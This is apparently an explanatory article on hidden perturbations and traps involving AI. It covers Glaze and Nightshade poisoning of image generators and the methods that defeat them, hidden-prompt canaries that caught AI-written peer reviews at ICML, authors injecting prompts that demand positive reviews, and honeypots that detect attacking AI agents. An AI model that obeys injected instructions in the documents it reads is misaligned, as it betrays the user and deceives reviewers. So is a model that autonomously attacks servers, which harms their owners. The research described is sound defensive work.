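To test the idea, they altered small photographs until a network mistook each one for something else, then relabelled them to match its mistakes. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures, most of which a person would call mislabelled. It then recognised 63.3% of unaltered photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a network trained normally. In a stricter version, they gave every picture of one kind the same wrong label, so that visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong answer. The new network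 still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something true about the objects from alterations that people could not see.

This account probably does not cover every perturbation. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that misled a network, but a new network learned nothing useful from them.

### Effects on people

Adversarial perturbations can also shift human judgement slightly. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered photographs for about a fifteenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. The alterations, which changed colour values by up to 32 steps, made people more likely to choose the label the researchers intended.

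Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat. Only one version had been altered to make models see a cat. People chose that version slightly but reliably more often than chance, even when no colour value had moved by more than 2 steps. So people and models are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but an alteration that barely affects people can completely change a model's answer.

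### Glaze

Anyone can teach an image generator to copy a living artist by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further, on the artist's work. This works with models such as Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from written descriptions. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), who introduced a protective tool in *Glaze*, report that it takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

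Their group at the University of Chicago built both Glaze and a second tool, Nightshade. Each makes a picture resemble a different one in the numbers that a generator uses to represent images. If F(x) stands for those numbers and t is the different picture, the software looks for a change δ that minimises:

distance(F(x + δ), F(t)), with visible change below p

For Glaze, t is the same picture redrawn in another style. The Glaze Project gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that looks unchanged to people but registers with a model as something like a Jackson Pollock painting. A generator fine-tuned on such pictures should learn the wrong style. The limit p applies to LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two images look to a person, rather than to each pixel as ε does.

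Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists. When a generator had learned from unprotected work by living artists, respondents rated the artist's style as protected only 4.6% of the time. With Glaze, this rose to 94.3%. It was still 87.2% when Glaze had altered only a quarter of the artist's pictures, and above 85% against the countermeasures the researchers tried.

More than 92% of the artists were willing to post pictures altered at the recommended strength, and nearly a third would have accepted a much stronger setting with plainly visible effects. Many already shrank or watermarked their work before posting it.

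The ratings may make Glaze look more effective than it is. Volunteers came through artists' professional networks, and 97% of artists in the survey expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security, so many volunteers probably wanted Glaze to work. Protection also counted as successful when the copy was simply a bad picture, though this is reasonable because a bad picture is unlikely to take an artist's customers.

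### Nightshade

Glaze protects one artist against one person's fine-tuned copy of a generator. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed *Nightshade* to damage the original generator for everyone who uses it if a company trains it on pictures scraped from the web without permission. Here t shows a different subject from the original picture. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but the numbers a model computes from it resemble those for a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, a generator draws cats when users ask for dogs, without the special trigger that a backdoor needs.

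A few pictures can have a large effect because most subjects make up a tiny share of the training data. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, 92% of subjects each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions. Shan and colleagues tested one generator trained from scratch on a million images and three existing ones updated with 100,000 new images. About 50 Nightshade pictures of a subject made the generators draw the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time, and 200 raised that to more than 84%. The damage spread to related words, so altered pictures of dogs also spoiled the results for "puppy".

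Misleading a generator trained from scratch on a large collection would take many more altered images. Shan and colleagues found that the number needed rose in proportion to the number of ordinary pictures of related subjects, and averaged about 2% of it. The 600-million-image collection has about 620,000 images related to dragons, so at that rate Nightshade would need about 12,500 altered ones.

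Shan and colleagues also report that altering pictures of enough subjects can ruin a generator's pictures of everything. Quality fell sharply once the training data included 100 altered pictures for each of 250 subjects. Those 25,000 altered pictures were added to 100,000 ordinary ones, so they made up a fifth of the data. Artists could hardly reach that share of a collection scraped from the whole web.

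There seems to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial generator, though a company would have little reason to announce it.

### An independent test of Glaze

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested how well Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, withstand attempts to get around them. Their paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The researchers protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, then tried four ways of copying the artists' styles anyway.

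They then showed people pairs of generated pictures. One came from a generator trained on protected art and the other from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five people judged each pair, with ten pairs per artist, and the researchers calculated:

success rate = judgements preferring the picture from protected art / all judgements

A rate near 0% means that the protection worked. A rate of 50% means that it made no difference.

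With the most effective of the four methods, the median rate was above 40% for all three tools. Even with no attempt to defeat Glaze, people preferred the picture from protected art 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original results imply a rate of at most 10%. They think their rate was higher because they used a different common program for fine-tuning. If so, a forger could weaken Glaze by accident.

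They describe the best results as indistinguishable from copying unprotected art, which is slightly too strong. Averages of 42% for historical artists and 44% for contemporary ones, over hundreds of judgements, suggest that a little protection remained. When they picked the best of the four results for each picture, people preferred it to the picture from unprotected art, but the forger had four attempts with the protected art and only one with the unprotected art.

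A rate of 50% also doesn't prove that a copy was good. In many cases where everyone preferred the picture from unprotected art, neither picture matched the artist's style well. The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to help show the limits of protective tools. Artists might have noticed more differences, but the researchers point out that an artist's customers are often not artists.

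In 2023 another group claimed to have defeated Glaze with a method called IMPRESS. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that the method had little effect for artists who were not famous enough for the generator to already know their style. In Hönig and colleagues' later test, their best method worked about equally well for artists whose style the generator already knew and for those whose style it did not.

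### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze Project thanked Hönig and colleagues for sharing their results before publication, and confirmed that the best method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It argued that the method often damaged the picture, especially faces and textured art. After receiving the researchers' code, the team acknowledged that this code produced better pictures than its own imitation of the method.

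The team released version 2.1 and said it gave stronger protection, but supported this with sample pictures instead of a new survey of artists. Later the same year, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results in removing version 2.1's alterations.

The two groups disagree most about whether an imperfect tool is worth releasing. The Glaze team compares its work to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways around them. It describes the paper by Hönig and colleagues as claiming that imperfect protection is worse than none. Their warning is narrower, that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. This is plausible, since 53% of the surveyed artists who posted work online expected to remove some of it or post less because of AI.

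### LightShed

At the USENIX Security conference, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented *LightShed*, a system that detects protected pictures and removes the protection. In the test, it identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the unaltered ones. A single LightShed model could recognise pictures altered by several tools, and the researchers report that it also works against Glaze.

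Nightshade's designers had tested several detectors, and none caught more than 47% of its pictures, even when allowed to wrongly flag one ordinary picture in ten. LightShed came out less than two years after their paper. If a company's detector misses only 0.02% of Nightshade pictures, getting 100 past it would take 500,000 altered pictures of the same subject. LightShed may do worse on pictures from the open web than it did in the test, but it would have to do far worse for Nightshade to work as intended.

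False positives matter much less here than in systems that check people. If a company's detector wrongly flagged one ordinary picture in 100,000, the company would lose 50,000 pictures out of 5 billion, too few for it to miss.

Detection alone might suit artists. Shan and colleagues argued that if companies detected Nightshade pictures and left them out of training, Nightshade would at least serve as a "do not train" label. LightShed weakens this argument because it removes the alteration as well as detecting it, so a company could clean the picture and train on it anyway.

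Foerster and colleagues share their code only on request and only for research. They say on LightShed's website that they want to help develop better protection. "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk," Foerster told the University of Cambridge.

### The advantage of moving last

Hönig and colleagues argue that this weakness is inherent in protecting published images, because an artist has to choose the alteration before posting a picture and a forger can adapt to it later. The protection fails if anyone finds a single method that defeats it. Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made the same argument in 2021 about tools that altered personal photographs to defeat facial recognition.

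Even a small yearly risk adds up. If there is a 20% chance each year that somebody publishes an effective countermeasure, the chance that a picture is still protected after ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The problem is smaller for CAPTCHAs, which a website can replace, than for an artist's picture, which may need protection for years. In 2017, Margarita Osadchy and colleagues proposed DeepCAPTCHA, which used adversarial perturbations to stop programs from recognising pictures that people could still identify easily. They designed the perturbations to withstand standard ways of cleaning up an image. Attackers who later defeated the perturbations would have gained nothing from old copies, because each challenge matters only for a minute or so.

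An updated version of Glaze protects new pictures, but it protects old ones only where the artist can replace every copy. A forger who needs just 20 pictures can ignore the new ones and use those with older protection or none. The Glaze team overlooks this difference when it compares Glaze to virus scanners, since an updated scanner protects the same computer that the old one did.

Artists may not need permanent protection. More than 81% of those in the Glaze survey said that their style had changed during their career, and half of those artists were less worried about someone copying their old style. A tool that worked for three years could protect such an artist's current style for much of the time that protection mattered.

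A forger could have copied Glaze-protected art from the day the tool was released in March 2023. Hönig and colleagues published their results fifteen months later, but their most successful methods used only techniques that existed before the protection tools did. LightShed is a better example of a later attack defeating an earlier defence.

### Raising the cost of copying

*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes Nightshade's designers as wanting to add "a small incremental price" to each picture that a company takes without permission, so that paying artists becomes a realistic alternative. They never expected the tool to stop every company. Their argument resembles the case for CAPTCHAs that bots can solve only at a price, and it depends on how the added price compares with what artists would charge.

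Suppose a company rents graphics processors at $2 an hour and each can check 20 pictures a second. Each check would cost about 0.003 cents, so checking 5 billion pictures would cost about $140,000. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 by Shan and colleagues' figures, so the checks would add almost a quarter to that. But even at one cent per picture, a licence would cost about 360 times as much as a check. Nightshade would therefore give the company a reason to buy a detector long before it gave the company a reason to pay artists.

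The price might still deter a company that has no detector, or one that worries about how deliberately removing an artist's protection would look in court. Neither effect depends much on whether the perturbation can survive a technical attack.

How well Glaze protects an artist depends on how much effort a forger will make to copy that artist's style. Someone copying for fun may give up when the first result looks wrong, but someone who can sell the copies has a reason to try again. Hönig and colleagues found that trying again took little extra effort or expertise. Glaze can therefore reduce casual copying without protecting the artists whose work is most profitable to copy, and artists can't check how well it protects their own style.

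### Glaze and Nightshade in 2026

The Chicago group is still supporting its tools. In November 2026, The Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* offered Glaze 2.2 for Windows, with support for newer graphics cards. Artists without a suitable computer can ask for an invitation to a free web version. In December 2025, The Glaze Project (2025) announced a nonprofit organisation called ETCH. The group's leader, Ben Zhao, was due to speak about lessons from both tools on 30 September 2026, according to IEEE's *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*.

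It is unclear how many artists still use the tools. Glaze and Nightshade had been downloaded more than 8.8 million times by 2025, according to LightShed's website, but one person may download several versions, and not everyone who downloads a tool necessarily uses it to protect a picture.

The Glaze Project tells artists that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and works less well for styles that image generators have already learned, such as impressionism. Its page explaining Glaze lists only two known attacks, IMPRESS and the one by Hönig and colleagues, so an artist who relies on that page would not learn about LightShed, the most recent major attack on both tools.

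The published tests are also weak evidence about current generators. Hönig and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, as did most of the original Glaze tests. Newer systems may respond differently to the alterations, and some can imitate a well-known style without fine-tuning. In March 2025, ChatGPT users posted huge numbers of pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. Altering new pictures could not have prevented that, because the model had already learned the style.

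## Hidden instructions that expose AI-written peer reviews

Glaze and Nightshade alter pictures so that a model learns the wrong thing. Hidden text can be used more narrowly, to show that somebody gave a document to a model. Organisers of scientific conferences began using it on a large scale in 2026 to detect AI-written peer reviews.

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers before publication, usually anonymously and without pay. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where the reviewing load has grown quickly. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Some reviewers cope by uploading a paper to a chatbot and submitting what it writes. The authors then don't get the expert judgement they were promised,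 and an outside company may receive their unpublished work.

### Two rules for reviewers

ICML banned language models from reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers surveyed past reviewers and found them divided. About 40% of the 74 people who answered one survey strongly preferred a complete ban, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed some use, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. They therefore set up two policies:

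- The conservative policy banned language models at every stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as web search and spelling checkers.
- The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Authors could insist on the conservative policy for their paper, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the conservative one. Reviewers were also asked on the review form to confirm that they had followed their assigned policy.

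ICML could punish violations because most papers needed an author nominated as a "reciprocal reviewer" of other people's papers. ICML warned that reviewers who failed in their duties could have all their own papers rejected.

### Two phrases for each paper

For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of about 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for a language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file to a model and pasted in the answer would probably submit a review containing both. Software searched the reviews for the assigned phrases, and a person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

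*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the canary flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. They also removed 51 reviewers from the conference's pool because the canary had flagged more than half of their reviews.

Some reports give the number of reviewers as 398 instead of 506. The original announcement, on 18 March, wrongly linked all 506 to the rejected papers. According to a correction on 26 March, the 497 rejected papers belonged to 398 of them, who were reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so their violations led to no rejections.

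The canary flagged 795 reviews, or 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 that Kim and colleagues say were written under the conservative policy, which banned any use of a language model. The announcement's figure of about 1% is a share of all reviews, including those written under the permissive policy.

### Why false flags are so unlikely

Most AI-text detectors judge writing style, so their error rates have to be estimated from examples of human writing. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, reports that audits of Pangram, a commercial detector, found a false positive rate below 0.1%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 53 false accusations in 53,000 human-written reviews. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) adds that the same person may be falsely accused repeatedly, because some people naturally write like a language model. People's style also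 changes as they read more AI-generated text.

ICML's canary avoids this problem because the organisers choose the phrases at random. Suppose a person writes a review without seeing the hidden text, and the review happens to contain n phrases from the dictionary. It contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of phrases, out of 170,000 × 169,999 / 2 possible pairs, or about 14.4 billion. Each pair was equally likely to be the assigned one, so:

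P(false flag) = n(n − 1) / (170,000 × 169,999)

A review with 20 dictionary phrases contains 190 pairs, so its chance of a false flag is about 1.3 in 100 million. If all 53,000 reviews were like that, the expected number of false flags would be about 0.0007, or about 0.001 with the permissive policy's 34,000 reviews included. If the organisers had assigned one phrase instead of two, they could have expected about six false flags among the 53,000 reviews.

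The calculation holds for any text a person might write, whatever its style. It depends only on the number of dictionary phrases, which the organisers can count. They put the chance of at least one false flag among the conservative policy's reviews at 0.0001, which matches this formula if a typical review contains about eight dictionary phrases.

Rao and colleagues, whose method ICML adapted, had proved a similar guarantee for a single assigned phrase. If a test ignores any review containing more than k of the |W| phrases in the dictionary, its false positive rate is at most k/|W|. For a whole conference, they count the dictionary phrases in each review and add up the counts. If the total is no more than α|W|, the chance of any false flag is at most α. If it is higher, their method sets aside the reviews or phrases that contribute most to the total, without looking at which phrases were assigned.

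A larger dictionary of hidden phrases lets the method detect more AI-written reviews. Rao and colleagues tested their method on 10,022 reviews from 2021 and 28,028 from 2024, adding 100 AI-written reviews that contained their assigned phrase. With a dictionary of 109,989 invented citations, it found at least 92% of the added reviews and falsely flagged no reviews. With only 1,000 technical terms, it again falsely flagged no reviews but found at most 4% of the added ones, because avoiding errors meant discarding so much. ICML drew two phrases, which gave it about 130,000 times as many possibilities as the citation test.

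The guarantee covers only chance matches. It does not apply when a reviewer finds the hidden text, for example because screen-reading software reads it aloud, and repeats a phrase thinking it is part of the paper. The human check matters most in such cases. A flag also doesn't show how much of a review a model wrote. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

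### Why 1% is a lower bound

If a share u of reviews break the rule and the canary catches a share d of those, then the share it flags is:

f = u × d

False flags are too rare to matter here. Since d cannot exceed 1, the true share u is at least f, and it is much larger if the canary misses most violations.

The method misses some AI-written reviews partly because models do not always follow the hidden instruction. Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers found that most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. If the rate were exactly 80% and nothing else had gone wrong, the 1.5% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.9%.

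But reviewers could also avoid detection, deliberately or not. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the canary was easy to circumvent, that its existence was public for almost the whole review period, and that it might catch only the most careless users. Someone who asks a chatbot to list a paper's weaknesses and then rewords them will probably leave out the assigned phrases, so a missing phrase is no evidence that a person did the work. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which applies the same idea to homework, makes this point about students who retype the question by hand.

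The canary misses much of the language model use among reviewers under the permissive policy. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey after the review process ended, 91.5% of these reviewers said they had used a language model, but only 2.9% of the reviews written under that policy contained both assigned phrases. Much of the use was for polishing text or understanding the paper, which need not put either phrase in the review. But 16.2% of these reviewers admitted using a model to draft an outline or part of a review, which even the permissive policy banned.

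Under the conservative policy, 165 of 732 survey respondents (22.5%) admitted using a model. The survey excluded reviewers the canary had already caught. The canary caught 506 of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under this policy, or between 4% and 5%. If the respondents were typical, the canary caught about one in six of the reviewers who broke the rule. That estimate is rough, because fewer than one in ten eligible reviewers responded, and highly rated reviewers were overrepresented.

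The pattern of flags also suggests that many AI-written reviews were missed. Reviewers under the conservative policy wrote about five reviews each. If someone pasted in AI-written text for all five, and each review had an 80% chance of being caught, there would be a 94% chance of more than half being flagged. But only 51 of the 506 reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged. Most of the others must have used a model for only some of their reviews, or edited the assigned phrases out of the rest without realising what they were.

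Pangram's results suggest far more AI use. In a sample of reviews of papers under the conservative policy, it classified only 52.2% as written by a person. Some of the rest may be misclassified, or written by people who used a permitted grammar checker. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Pangram classified 21% of 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

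The ban had some effect. Among reviewers ICML randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive one. A detection error that affected both groups equally could not explain the difference.

### Authors who asked for good reviews

Before the organisers hid text in papers, some authors had done so to get better reviews. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*. One instruction, written in white text, was to give only a positive review.

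The idea may have come from two attempts to warn about it. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, traces it to a November 2024 social media post and a research paper from the following month.

Some authors exposed their hidden instructions by posting their papers in an online archive that lets readers download the source files, where the instructions were plainly visible. At least 17 papers contained them, according to the APA Blog's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025). The wording was often identical, so authors were probably copying it from one another.

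One such author, whose paper a conference had rejected for misconduct, defended the practice to the blog. The author believed that an AI-written review had caused an earlier paper to be rejected, and argued that hidden text harms nobody who follows the rules, comparing it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it. ICML disagrees, arguing that offering a reviewer a bribe is misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept it.

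ICML's comparison better fits an instruction to praise the paper, because the author gains an advantage over honest competitors whenever the instruction works. The hot sauce comparison fits an instruction that only reveals AI use. ICML drew the same distinction in February 2026. It banned prompt injection by authors but told reviewers that it would not penalise papers whose hidden text was meant only to detect language models.

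The practice has continued and spread beyond computer science. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that a biomechanics journal had published a paper containing a hidden request for a positive review, and that the publisher had since retracted it. The article also described an instruction hidden in a figure in a preprint, a version of a paper posted before publication. The letters were tiny and matched the colour of the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found the instruction by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". The journal version did not contain the instruction.

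### Reviewers who blamed the authors

A reviewer who finds hidden text in a paper now has to work out who put it there. This caused trouble at NeurIPS 2026, which banned reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots and added hidden instructions to catch those who did. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports the case of Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover. Auer sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. When he found an instruction in the first of the eight papers he had to review, he assumed the authors were cheating and rejected the paper. He withdrew the accusation after finding similar text in a second paper and reading an online discussion.

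The organisers said they were telling any reviewer who noticed the text not to penalise the paper. That helps only if the reviewer contacts them, and Auer suspects that other papers may have been rejected by mistake. The statistical guarantee does not cover this kind of error, which harms authors who did nothing wrong. ICML offered some protection by instructing reviewers who suspected an injection to report it and review the rest of the paper as normal.

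NeurIPS may also have weaker protection against false flags. The phrases The Transmitter quotes include "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If every paper had the same phrases, the calculation for ICML would not apply, and the organisers would have to estimate how often people use those phrases. NeurIPS declined to give details because disclosing them would make the canary less effective, so it is unclear how it chose the phrases or what other evidence it required.

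### Is it fair to test reviewers secretly?

Auer objects mainly that setting a trap treats reviewers as suspects and so damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Atito argues that hidden instructions cannot fix peer review's larger problems, and that people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the most visible part of the process.

Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort and helped invent the method, replied that it had identified hundreds of reviewers who were breaking the rules. Shah also reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of colleagues who paste in AI-written reviews. This shows that the canary works and that many people like it, but it doesn't quite answer Auer, because a popular trap can still make reviewers feel distrusted. Authors also need to trust the process, though, and those who had insisted on a review without AI had no other reliable way to learn that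 a reviewer had used it anyway.

ICML's test is easier to defend than most secret tests because its reviewers had agreed to a specific rule, and many had chosen it. They could also have learned during the review period that the organisers were checking, as only the phrases had to stay secret.

The punishment is harder to justify. Most papers have several authors, so rejecting 497 papers also punished people who had never seen the offending reviews. ICML had announced this possibility in advance, and the risk of rejection gives co-authors a reason to nominate a reliable reviewer. But they cannot watch how that person writes a confidential review. The penalty also falls more on carelessness than on dishonesty, since a reviewer who used a model just as much but rewrote its answer would usually go undetected.

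It is unclear how much harm the banned use did. Kim and colleagues compared papers that ICML had randomly assigned to the two policies. ICML accepted 27.0% of papers under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Review scores were also almost identical. A review written entirely by a chatbot could still be harmful, because the experiment compared two policies that many people broke, and an average over thousands of papers can hide unfair decisions about individual ones.

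Marie Soulière, head of editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, said the case shows a need for clear guidance on responsible AI use (Library Learning Space, 2026). Some reviewers in the ICML survey did say they were unsure what was allowed. Such uncertainty is easier to excuse under the permissive policy, which has a long list of permitted and banned uses, than under a complete ban.

### A canary that depends on a security flaw

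The organisers' canary and the authors' requests for praise both work because a model follows an instruction it finds in a document, although the user asked only for a review. The text gives the model no reliable way to distinguish a conference's instruction from a cheating author's. Training models to ignore instructions in the material they process will therefore disable both.

Developers have good reason to make models ignore hidden instructions, because attackers can use such instructions to take control of AI agents. Conferences that use AI in reviewing have a reason too, since their systems would be easy to manipulate if they obeyed hidden text. NeurIPS says it is testing its own language model to help reviewers, and AAAI, another AI conference, has tried fully automated reviews. *SafeReview* (2026) proposes a defence for such systems, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tests how well models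 resist injections when they review papers. A conference with its own AI reviewer therefore needs that model to ignore hidden instructions while hoping that reviewers' private chatbots obey them.

As models improve, the canary will miss more violations without producing more false accusations. If models followed the instruction 8% of the time instead of 80%, the same misconduct that produced ICML's 795 flags would produce only about 80. Organisers who looked only at the number of flags might conclude that reviewers had become more honest. To avoid this mistake, they would have to test the latest models before every conference, as ICML did, and adjust for the results.

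Several respondents to the ICML survey praised the canary but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. That was premature, since the canary had caught 506 people a few months earlier even though its existence was public. But it will stop working if developers fix the flaw it relies on, which they are trying to do. Respondents suggested two alternatives that do not depend on that flaw. Conferences could provide an approved model that records how reviewers use it, though reviewers could still use another one in private. Conferences could also hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews, however they wrote them, but someone would then have to check that quality.

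## Hidden links and text that catch crawlers and AI agents

The peer-review canary works only if a model follows an instruction. Other traps rely on what software does anyway, such as following links or memorising the text it trains on. People rarely trigger these traps because they cannot see the bait or have no reason to take it.

### Links into a maze

AI companies collect training text with crawlers, programs that download a page and follow its links to more pages. Cloudflare counted more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers on its network in early 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), when a website blocks a crawler that ignores its rules, the crawler's operator learns that it needs to try something else. Cloudflare therefore began offering AI Labyrinth, which adds hidden links to the pages it sends to suspected AI scrapers.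 The links lead to a series of AI-generated pages that contain real scientific facts, to avoid spreading misinformation, but nothing from the website itself.

A visitor that goes several links deep is almost certainly software that ignores instructions not to follow them. Cloudflare records the visitor's technical details to help recognise it in future. The record doesn't show who runs the crawler or why they want the text.

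A visitor that never follows the links could be a person, a crawler that obeys the rules, or one that has learned to avoid hidden links, as Cloudflare says many bots now do. It could also be a crawler that passes for a person and so never received the links, since only suspected scrapers get them. AI Labyrinth is therefore better at confirming suspicions than at finding new suspects, although the details of a crawler it catches may help to identify similar ones.

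Cloudflare still offers the tool, according to its documentation page *AI Labyrinth*, updated in August 2026. Neither that page nor the original announcement reports how many crawlers the tool has caught, how often it was wrong, or whether any crawler operator gave up. There seem to be no independent figures either. Fayolle and colleagues left the tool out of their tests of bot defences because it diverts bots that Cloudflare has already identified rather than blocking them.

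Similar tools do catch some crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of two other mazes and of a service that feeds crawlers deliberately faulty text and code. It found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. One maze page had also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. The 564 documents are a tiny fraction of Common Crawl's billions of pages, and these findings don't show that the mazes did anyone much harm.

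### Decoy servers

A honeypot is a decoy that security researchers use to attract and study attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one built at Palisade Research to find out how often AI agents attack ordinary servers. It imitates a badly protected server that accepts remote logins, and it has to distinguish agents from scripts and people.

To rule out scripts, the researchers planted requests in the server's messages, such as one to enter the name of the first US president. Scripts that run fixed commands can't understand these requests, but people can, so the researchers also timed the replies to rule out people. Their own test agents, which used GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. The researchers needed both tests because most scripts reply as fast as the agents.

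Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* logged 8,130,731 attempts in about three months and flagged eight as possible AI agents. By December 2025, its dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 flagged, or about one in 1.2 million. The dashboard lists only three of the 14 as "confirmed", which means just that they also passed the timing test. The 14 came from seven network addresses, two of them nearly identical, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

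With so many interactions, wrongly flagging even one visitor in a million would have produced about 17 false detections, more than the total number flagged. The most likely mistake is flagging a curious person who plays along. In one session, the visitor answered the request but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. The three detections that passed both tests are more convincing. Even so, one of the two researchers acknowledges in *Hunting for AI Hackers* that the method could produce false positives and miss advanced agents.

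The honeypot could have missed some agents. An agent that ignored the planted request would look like a script, and one that reasoned for ten seconds before answering would look like a person. But even if the honeypot missed 99% of agents, they would have made up only about one in 12,000 interactions, so it is fairly safe to conclude that agents were rare in mass attacks on weak servers up to 2025. The honeypot provides no evidence about attackers who choose valuable targets, or about attacks in 2026.

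Planted requests are also becoming less effective. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist them. It also cites an attacking agent that recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt included clues about them, and 19% without the clues. The paper's own decoys require the agent to supply information, such as a written record of a change, to get something it is seeking, so they don't depend on the agent obeying a planted instruction. The researchers then compare the agent's writing with samples from known models. This comparison, combined with any model name the agent gave, identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. All the visitors in the test were agents, so the result does not show how well the method would separate agents from people.

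### Traps that stop an attacking agent

Defenders can also use traps to try to stop an attack. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) reports a 100% success rate in protecting 11 practice machines by planting misleading information on them. The attacker, an agent based on GPT-4o, broke into seven of the machines without the traps and none with them. The other four provide little evidence about the defence, because the agent failed to break into them even without the traps.

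Individual traps were less reliable, working between 55% and 68% of the time on average across four models from 2024, but each machine was safer because it contained ten. One agent that had been warned about the traps fell for only about 1% of them, but it also rejected 94% of the harmless material, which left it unable to do its job. A combination of several detectors worked better, missing 14% of the traps and rejecting 25% of the harmless material. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that at least one of ten traps would still catch an attacker using this combination 78% of the time, assuming that each trap works independently. Newer models may be better at telling false information from true.

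### Copyright traps

Mapmakers sometimes added a fake street so that a rival's map showing it would prove copying. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted this idea to AI training in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They generated unusual sequences of text, inserted each one into a different book, and had the books included in the training data of a new 1.3-billion-parameter model, which trained on 3 trillion tokens.

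A model may never repeat a trap, so the researchers measured how well it predicted the trap's text. For a sequence X of n tokens:

loss(X) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A low loss means that the text did not surprise the model. Because some sequences are easy for any model to predict, the researchers divided by the loss of a second model that had not trained on the trap:

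score(X) = loss of the tested model / loss of the second model

They then compared the traps' scores with those of similar sequences they had kept out of the training data. The table gives the AUC for telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
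| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest traps, repeated 1,000 times, worked reasonably well. The copies add 100,000 tokens to a book, slightly more than the books' average length. A news publisher could more easily spread the copies over thousands of articles. Larger models generally memorise more, so fewer copies might be enough.

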